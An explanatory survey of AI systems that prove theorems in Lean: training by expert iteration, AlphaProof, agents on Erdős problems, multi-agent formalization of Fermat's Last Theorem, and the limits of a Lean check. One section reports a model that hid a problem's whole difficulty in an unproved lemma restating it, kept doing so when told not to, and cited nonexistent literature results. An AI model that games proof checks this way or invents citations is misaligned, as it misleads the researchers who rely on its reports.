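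A strong enough model can also solve olympiad geometry problems without a geometry engine. At the 2025 olympiad, Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, with proofs in ordinary language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that all five solutions received full credit. Moalla and colleagues' simple loop later solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad in Lean. The contest normally includes geometry, so LEAP's low score may be due more to the tools and models of early 2026 than to a lasting limit.

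## Whether training absorbs what search contributed

AlphaGeometry's language model learned geometry entirely from proofs that its symbolic engine produced, so some of the credit for the model's constructions belongs to the engine. Many ablations undercount this kind of contribution. Researchers switch off a prover's search and take the drop in score as the search's value, but a model trained on proofs from an earlier search keeps part of what that search contributed, and the ablation credits that part to the model.

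### Expert iteration

The usual way to train a prover on its own proofs is expert iteration, which GPT-f used in 2020. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical version:

1. The current model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved.
2. The proof assistant checks every attempt, and the system keeps only the valid proofs.
3. These proofs join the training data, and the developers train the model on the larger set.
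4. The improved model starts the next round.

For a made-up example, take 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard problems. The first model proves them in 20%, 2% and 0.2% of attempts respectively. Suppose that each round of retraining triples these chances, up to a limit of 90%:

| Round | Easy | Medium | Hard | Solved with one attempt, of 300 | Solved within 32 attempts, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
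| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 22 | 154 |
| 2 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% | 67 | 204 |
| 3 | 90% | 18% | 1.8% | 110 | 244 |
| 4 | 90% | 54% | 5.4% | 149 | 283 |

By round 4, the model solves 149 problems with one attempt each, almost as many as it solved with 32 attempts each in round 1. If we tested only the final model with a single attempt, we would give it all the credit for those problems, even though it improved by training on proofs that took up to 32 attempts to find. With one attempt per problem, the first round would have produced about 22 proofs instead of 154, and probably none for the hard problems.

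In practice, gains are less regular and eventually level off. The model also learns nothing from a problem until some attempt at it succeeds, so developers look for ways to get useful proofs from problems that are still too hard.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses tree search to find the proofs it trains on. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, November 2025) describes the system in full.

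Its proof network is a transformer with three billion parameters that suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Both outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search of the kind described earlier.

When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, the search adds an AND node. It favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, and it measures the remaining proof by its longest branch, which rewards tactics that divide the work evenly. If one tactic leaves subgoals that need 3 and 8 steps, the remaining length counts as 8. If another leaves subgoals that need 5 and 6 steps, it counts as 6, although both leave 11 steps in total.

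DeepMind trained the network in three stages, with an optional fourth for a particular problem:

1. **General text.** The network learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, with all Lean code removed.
2. **Human proofs.** It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Mathlib proofs.
3. **Its own proofs.** A version of Gemini translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from its successes.
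4. **Variants of the target.** For a problem it can't solve, AlphaProof can repeat the third stage on statements related to that problem.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a reward for success. It closely resembles expert iteration because failed attempts don't change the network. The translator often mistranslated problems. Before the 2024 olympiad, it correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on the first try. But a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training because it is a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

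The system devoted most of its effort to problems it solved only some of the time. According to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, each problem started with a budget of 250 rounds of search, which grew by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000 rounds. The third stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is a Google AI chip), and the translation took about 100,000 more.

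Training greatly reduced the search that AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search, a score that earlier versions could not reach even with far more. This is strong evidence that the network had absorbed some of what search contributed. It had not absorbed everything, because the final network still gained from a longer search:

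| Method | Time per problem on one TPU | Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the last two rows, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each target theorem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. AlphaProof then trained on these variants together with the target. If every attempt at the target fails, the network can still learn from proofs of easier variants.

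The table doesn't show how much better training on variants is than searching for longer, because the last row used 1,000 times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computation by 360 and added 10.5 percentage points on the olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems. If each further doubling of computation had added as much on average, search would have reached about 56% and 53% with 500 days per problem, not far below the scores for training on variants. Gains from search usually level off, so the true advantage of training on variants is probably larger.

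The gains also differed by subject. After 500 days per problem, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

The 2024 olympiad had the same pattern. AlphaProof solved the two algebra problems and the number theory problem after two to three days of training on variants of each. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

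These comparisons vary the length of training and the amount of search, but every network from the third stage onward learned from proofs that tree search had found. Measuring the full contribution of search would require training the same network on the same problems, with the same computation, but only on proofs found by independent attempts without a tree. Testing that network and the original with and without search would separate what search adds during training from what it adds afterwards.

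### Learning from decomposed and repaired proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from proofs assembled by a workflow that used two models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, wrote proof sketches, and a smaller prover with seven billion parameters tried to fill the gaps. Ren and colleagues selected problems that the small prover could not solve as a whole but for which it had proved every subgoal. They joined the subgoal proofs together and added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They trained a model with 671 billion parameters on a few hundred of these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model could write both the plan and the proof in one response.

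During reinforcement learning, the model's proofs often had a different structure from the decomposition in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues therefore penalised it early in training for leaving out lemmas from that decomposition, and they report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

The workflow solved 90.2% of the miniF2F validation problems, and the paper reports 91.0% for the trained model. These scores don't show whether the model absorbed the whole workflow, because the validation problems were part of the training material and the 91.0% combines 220 problems solved during training with two that the final model solved among the remaining 24. The held-out test problems are better evidence, and the model solved 88.9% of them without a separate planner.

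Ren and colleagues also compared two ways of using the large model on these test problems:

| Mode | Average tokens per attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 762 | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Reasoning first, then proof | 6,752 | 82.4% | 88.9% |

When the model reasoned through a plan in its response, 32 attempts solved more problems than 8,192 attempts without reasoning, and used about a twenty-ninth of the tokens. Some of the gain may come from training, because only the reasoning mode went through the reinforcement learning stage. In proof-only mode, the large model often added short comments resembling planning steps to its code, although the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

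*Goedel-Prover-V2*, also from 2025, trains a model to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages. When progress on human-written problems stalls, the system generates new ones of increasing difficulty. With 32 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 88.1% of miniF2F without repairs and 90.4% with them, a difference of about six problems. The smaller model solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 82.4% solved by DeepSeek's model, which is 80 times larger.

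Training can also make a model's attempts too similar, so making more of them helps less. *Goedel-Prover-V2* counters this by averaging model weights from several points in training. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) adds a workflow around the finished model that splits a theorem into smaller parts when a direct proof fails.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) keeps a workflow and trains its parts. One model learns to turn ordinary-language proofs into Lean sketches, with rewards based on a list of grading criteria. A second model proves the theorem lemma by lemma, using Lean as a tool.

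Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, from July 2026, describes a model that practised in simple loops during reinforcement learning. In one, it submitted proofs and revised them after reading Lean's errors. In the other, it worked as a coding agent that edited files, ran commands and continued after its conversation had been shortened. Allowing longer attempts still made an enormous difference. These are the results on PutnamBench with eight attempts per problem:

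| Token limit per attempt | Solved, of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

The trained model still needed the loop. Training may have made long runs more productive, but measuring that would require a version of the model that had never been trained in a loop. Mistral AI puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more per problem for Seed-Prover 1.5 at its high setting, which solved seven fewer problems.

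### Whether newer general models take over the workflow's job

All these provers had special training in Lean. Moalla and colleagues predict more broadly that new general-purpose models will "internalize the strategies that workflows prescribe".

General-purpose models have overtaken some specialised provers. In h1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 43 FATE-X problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also solved 50 problems from the solved subset of Formal Conjectures, as many as AlphaProof, with a spending limit below an estimated $0.30 per problem. It did this without h1's usual summaries, which a configuration error had switched off.

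The same loop also improves with newer models, as h1's results on FormalQualBench showed. On PutnamBench's version of the 2025 Putnam, replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 let h1 solve the one problem it had missed and cut the average cost from $25.97 to $7.87. The two models had the same token prices, so the savings came from using far fewer tokens.

However, a model that scores better in the same loop might plan better, make fewer mistakes in Lean, or remember more of Mathlib, and the score doesn't show which of these improved. If the model has learned the workflow's strategies, adding the workflow should help it less than it helped older models. LEAP's lead over Numina-Lean-Agent did shrink with a different pair of models, but that is only one comparison. MerLean's results in h1's comparison all use Opus 4.7, so they can't show whether its lead would shrink with a newer model.

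Newer models may also have been trained on the test problems. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after the 2025 Putnam, so their training data could include the problems, Lean versions of them or published solutions. The companies don't disclose whether it does, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect of such exposure. The companies may also have trained their models on Lean proofs found by search, in which case some of the improvement would again be due to search.

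Jiang and colleagues warn that comparisons between model generations have to account for changes in training data and in the controls against exposure to test material. Running the models in the same loop doesn't account for these changes. AlphaProof's developers had more control and removed material that was too similar to the tests from its training problems.

Exposure to the problems or their solutions in training can't explain every result. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems in h1, and Moalla and colleagues chose it because it predated the problems or their solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out before the 2026 olympiad. Gemini also solved all six olympiad problems in h1, but at an average cost of $54.37, more than six times that of the newer Sol, even though Sol's tokens cost two and a half times as much. This compares two companies' models on six problems,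 and it doesn't show that either model had learned a workflow's strategies.

A direct test would run a workflow and a simple loop with an older and a newer model, on the same budget. It would use two sets of problems of similar difficulty, one long public and one written after both models had finished training. The workflow's lead over the loop might then look like this, in percentage points (the figures are invented):

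| Model | Public problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 10 |
| Newer model, if it has learned the workflow's strategies | 2 | 2 |
| Newer model, if it has only seen the public solutions | 2 | 10 |

The new set would need several hundred problems. If the workflow and the loop get different results on a fifth of the problems, a set of 100 would give a standard error of about four points for the lead and about six for the change in the lead between the two models. The olympiad and the Putnam together supply only 18 problems a year, so most of the set would have to come from elsewhere, such as lemmas from mathematicians' unpublished work.

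## Unsolved problems and very long proofs as a test

Open problems avoid part of this difficulty, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has published. They are also a harder test of a scaffold. A competition problem is almost certainly true and has a fairly short proof, but an open conjecture may be false or far too hard, and nobody knows which lemmas would help. Storing lemmas and comparing plans should be useful here if they are useful anywhere.

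### Four agents on the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed more than 1,200 problems that Thomas Bloom has collected in an online catalogue. In May 2026, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried to prove some of them with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework. They built four agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs:

- **Agent A** is a simple loop in which the model leaves comments in the Lean file for its next session. Several copies can run at once, but they share nothing.
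- **Agent B** can also send the gaps in a proof sketch to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. AlphaProof runs only a short tree search here, without its slow training on variants of the problem.
- **Agent C** replaces the independent copies with ten provers that share a population of sketches. Each prover picks a sketch, revises it and puts the result back.
- **Agent D**, the full agent, combines B and C. It also stores every subgoal that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, and reuses the result when the same subgoal appears in another sketch.

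An evolutionary search like C's needs a score for unfinished work, but Lean reports only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and new they look. The software turns these rankings into ratings like those of chess players, rescales them to a number q between 0 and 1, and picks the sketch with the highest value of

q + 0.2 · √N / (v + 1)

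Here v is how often the provers have picked that sketch, and N is the total number of picks among the leading 64 sketches. Suppose N is 100. A sketch with q = 0.9 and 19 picks scores 0.9 + 2/20 = 1.0, while one with q = 0.6 and three picks scores 0.6 + 2/4 = 1.1, so the provers pick the second one next. The formula is close to the one used to choose tactics in a tree search, but here it is used to choose among whole sketches.

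Agent D attempted all 353 Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures as of February 2026 and proved nine, or 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Terence Tao had earlier put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

One of the nine, problem 12(i), dates from 1970. It asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, but which still has at least about √N elements up to every large N. The agent built the set from widely separated blocks. In slightly simplified form, the argument has two cases:

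- Suppose a, b and c are in the same block, with a the smallest. Each block runs from some number P to at most 1.1P, so b + c is more than 2a but no more than 2.2a. It can't be a multiple of a.
- Suppose b or c is in a later block. Each block has its own odd prime, which divides everything in the block and leaves remainder 1 in all later blocks. Dividing b + c by the prime of a's block therefore leaves remainder 1 or 2, but a multiple of a would leave 0.

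The rest of the proof shows that the blocks can be large enough. The problem statement mentions neither blocks nor primes, so this is a good example of a construction that the model supplied. However, an answer may not have been very hard to find, because someone noticed after the proof came out that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the question.

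### Taking the parts away

Chaudhuri and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine problems that D had solved. Agent A also solved all nine.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. Solving these problems required a strong model but not the extra structure. With either of two smaller Gemini models, Agent A solved none of the nine in 100 attempts at each problem, and giving one of those models access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof's tree search alone also solved none, with about 64 hours of computing on a specialised chip per problem.

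The structure did affect the cost. A or B was the cheapest on most problems. A and B performed about equally on four of the six problems the paper discusses in detail, and B was more efficient on 12(ii) and 125. D was two to five times cheaper than A and B on problems 138 and 125, but cost about twice as much on the others. These figures exclude AlphaProof's cost of about $60 per problem, which would not change the ranking much.

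Problem 125 was the hardest. It concerns numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, added to numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, and asks whether the sums keep a positive share of the whole numbers. (They don't, in the sense that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero as one counts further.) Chaudhuri and colleagues grouped A's and B's attempts in tens, to match the ten provers in each attempt by C or D:

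| Agent | Successes on problem 125 |
|---|---|
| A, simple loop | 1 of 10 groups |
| B, with AlphaProof | 2 of 10 groups |
| C, with shared sketches | 0 of 10 attempts |
| D, with both | 5 of 10 attempts |

D's lead over A looks large, but if the two were equally good, D would do at least this much better about 7% of the time.

In a further test, where only one prover drew sketches from the shared population, the full agent did worse than the simple loop. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that sharing sketches helps only as a way to coordinate several provers working at the same time.

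The choice of problems limits all these comparisons. Suppose two equally good agents each solve a random half of 20 problems. If researchers test the second agent only on the ten problems the first one solved, it will solve about five and look half as good. The selection put Agent A at the same kind of disadvantage, which makes its nine out of nine more impressive. Nobody ran A on the other 344 problems, so it might also have solved some that D missed.

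The cost per solved problem, a few hundred dollars, also leaves out the failures. If each of the 353 problems had cost $300, each solution would have cost nearly $12,000 in total. An unsolved problem probably cost more than a solved one, because the agent kept trying for up to 3,000 sessions.

### LEAP and h1 on the same problems

LEAP, the prover built around an AND/OR graph, also proved all nine. Kung and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave it the formal statements but no reference proofs or web access. They don't report the cost or the number of attempts. Since a simple loop had already solved the same nine with the same model, we can't tell from LEAP's success whether the graph helped.

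Moalla and colleagues provide better evidence on cost. They ran h1, their simple loop, 16 times on each of the six problems for which the Nexus paper plots results in its main text, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the averages for five of the six, without problem 125:

| System | Solve rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
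| Agent D, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

Counting h1's failed attempts raises its cost to $138. The Nexus agents' developers didn't publish what failed attempts cost, so there is no comparable figure for them. For h1, one long attempt was also cheaper than several shorter ones, since three parallel attempts cost $202 to reach the same solve rate.

All 16 of h1's attempts at problem 125 failed, each ending in a Lean timeout from which h1 couldn't recover. With that problem included, D solves 71.7% in one attempt and h1 solves 68.8%. Moalla and colleagues attribute the failures to the interface, not the model's mathematics. That may be right, but D may also have avoided such timeouts by splitting the proof into small lemmas, which Lean can usually check faster than one big argument. In one of D's sessions on this problem, AlphaProof proved all the lemmas except one, which the model assessed as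 too large and split. One of the new lemmas found scales at which a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, and another bounded the gaps between sums at those scales. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

The simple loop has since done better with a newer model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, including variants of two Erdős problems. Its success rate of 3.4% is close to D's 2.5%, though the problems and the models differ. Neither kind of system can yet solve most open problems.

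### Moving the difficulty into one lemma

Chaudhuri and colleagues looked at the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that D failed to solve. Often the model had proved everything except one helper lemma, which restated the original problem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. In other sketches, the model cited the unproved lemmas as known results from the literature, but no such results existed.

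Proving nine of the ten lemmas in a sketch achieves little if the tenth contains the whole difficulty. LEAP had this trouble on a Putnam problem when it ran without its reviewer. The trouble is worse on open questions, because often no one knows of an easier lemma.

Agent D had something like LEAP's reviewer, because the instructions to its rating model distinguished routine gaps from gaps that hide the main idea. The flawed sketches still ranked highest, perhaps because the population contained nothing better. LEVER's cost estimates are meant to catch such lemmas, but its experiments used Putnam problems that another agent had already solved.

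### Proofs too long for one conversation

The graph has a different job when the proof is already known but is too long for a model to keep in view. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, set out to formalize two recent research papers on Erdős problems. They found that a single agent on such a task tends to lose track of its goal, trust its own mistakes and damage one part of the proof while repairing another. Their system divides the work among agents that share one Lean file:

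1. One agent reads the paper and writes a blueprint, with every lemma stated in Lean and left unproved.
2. A second agent checks that the main theorems mean what the paper intends. It can report problems but can't edit the file.
3. In each round, software finds the lemmas whose dependencies all have proofs, and gives each to a separate worker. The worker first looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the lemma. It can edit only that lemma's proof and explanation, and add helper lemmas just before it.
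4. Another agent repairs faulty statements and whatever depends on them.

The software rejects any lemma that no later result uses. An earlier version stalled because an agent kept proving results that weren't needed for the paper.

All the agents ran on GPT-5.5. In three runs, they completed all seven target theorems:

| Run | Target theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
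| First paper | 4 | 111 | $257 |
| Second paper, problem 1196 | 1 | 44 | $189 |
| Second paper, problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 more | $624 |

The last run started from the finished graph of the run before it and reused all of it unchanged.

Many of the repairs were to theorem statements rather than proofs. Mathlib, for instance, defines the sum of a divergent series as 0. One target theorem gave an upper bound for a sum, so its formal version was trivially true for any divergent series. The agents fixed it by adding the hypothesis that the series converges.

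Zhang and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.5 without the graph. Their only comparison is with Aristotle, which failed on both papers after tens of hours but uses different models. The largest of the three files has 14,592 lines, only about twice as many as the longest proof by h1. So *LeanMarathon* shows that the design works at this length, but it leaves open whether a simple loop would have failed.

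### Fermat's Last Theorem

A much longer example followed in August 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a Lean version to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed one in 11 days. That proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib and about 1,800 times as many as h1's longest proof.

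The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems from a shared graph, plus about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside individual proof files.

In several earlier failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements.

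Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that letting many agents fill in each `sorry` in a shared set of files isn't enough, because the agents interfere with one another and a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proofs. If theorem B uses theorem A, B's proof needs only A's statement, so one agent can work on B while another is still proving A. A theorem can also have several proofs, so the platform's graph is in effect an AND/OR graph.

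The agents also used the graph to check one another's plans. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but another worked out that its proof needed Ribet's level-lowering theorem, one of the hardest parts of the argument, listed in the shared plan as months of work. Hidden difficulty of this kind had spoiled the Nexus sketches, but here an agent noticed it before the project had put much work into the lemma.

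The failed attempts are the best evidence so far that very long proofs need an explicit graph, but they aren't a controlled experiment, because Prove2Me also made compilation faster and let agents search for existing results by description. Anthropic doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Not every long project needs such a platform. Chen and colleagues cite one by Josef Urban in which a single coding agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology.

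Moalla and colleagues accept that h1, which works on one file, isn't suited to projects of this size. They write that such projects need a way to manage dependencies across files, and parallel agents that share intermediate results. But they would let the agents decide how to use these tools and communicate without a fixed hierarchy. The Fermat run was similar, since the agents wrote the statements and used the graph to decide what to prove next. The disagreement at this scale is therefore mainly about who controls the graph. In *LeanMarathon*, software assigns the lemmas and limits what each agent can edit.

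### Proofs found in prose first

The Fermat project started from a proof that people had found. During 2026, models also began to find major proofs in ordinary language and put them into Lean afterwards, if at all. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog for mathematicians. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude wrote a paper on a result it had found about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Two mathematicians checked the paper, and Claude also produced a formal proof.

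In AlphaProof Nexus, Lean's error messages guided every attempt, so the checker helped to find the proof. When the argument already exists in prose, the main idea does not come from a search over formal goals, and the prover only has to fill in the details and confirm them. Filling in the details is still hard, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no more olympiad-style problems in Lean with a correct proof to translate than without one.

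These results support the view that the model supplies what symbolic search lacks. They are weaker evidence about scaffolds, because finding a proof in prose can also require an elaborate scaffold. Moalla and colleagues mention OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

Finding a result and checking it are not always separate steps. Anthropic says Claude often writes Lean while it is still working on a new result and seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas.

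### What a Lean check establishes

OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. A reader still has to check a few things before concluding that a paper with Lean code is right, for reasons given in the Xena post.

The formal statement has to match the one in the paper. The post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
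```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It therefore has no valid proof. Other mistakes, like the one with the divergent series, make a statement too easy to prove, so a valid proof may establish very little.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves a conjecture of Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code for these theorems states the main results, and the author's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were finished.

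Sometimes the statement itself is very long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is spread over many journal articles. A reader would need to go through about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions just to understand the Lean statement. One writer who posted about the proof hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Lean accepted the proof, since a theorem this delicate would probably be false if one of them were wrong.

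Prove2Me tries to make this kind of checking easier. An agent that hasn't seen the original source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. People check only the main theorem, its definitions and some milestone lemmas. They don't need to review the thousands of lemmas in between, because a badly chosen one can waste effort but can't make the main theorem false.

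Someone also has to compile the code, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at the Fermat proof before its release, but his own computer ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm that the proof compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Finally, Lean itself can have bugs. In 2026 its kernel had one that made it unsound, meaning it could accept a proof of something false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that could make a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, appear with Lean's check marks beside it. For the real proof, Anthropic used Comparator to confirm that the statement matches Mathlib's version of the theorem. It also ran the proof through nanoda, a separately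 written checker, so an error would have to get past both programs.
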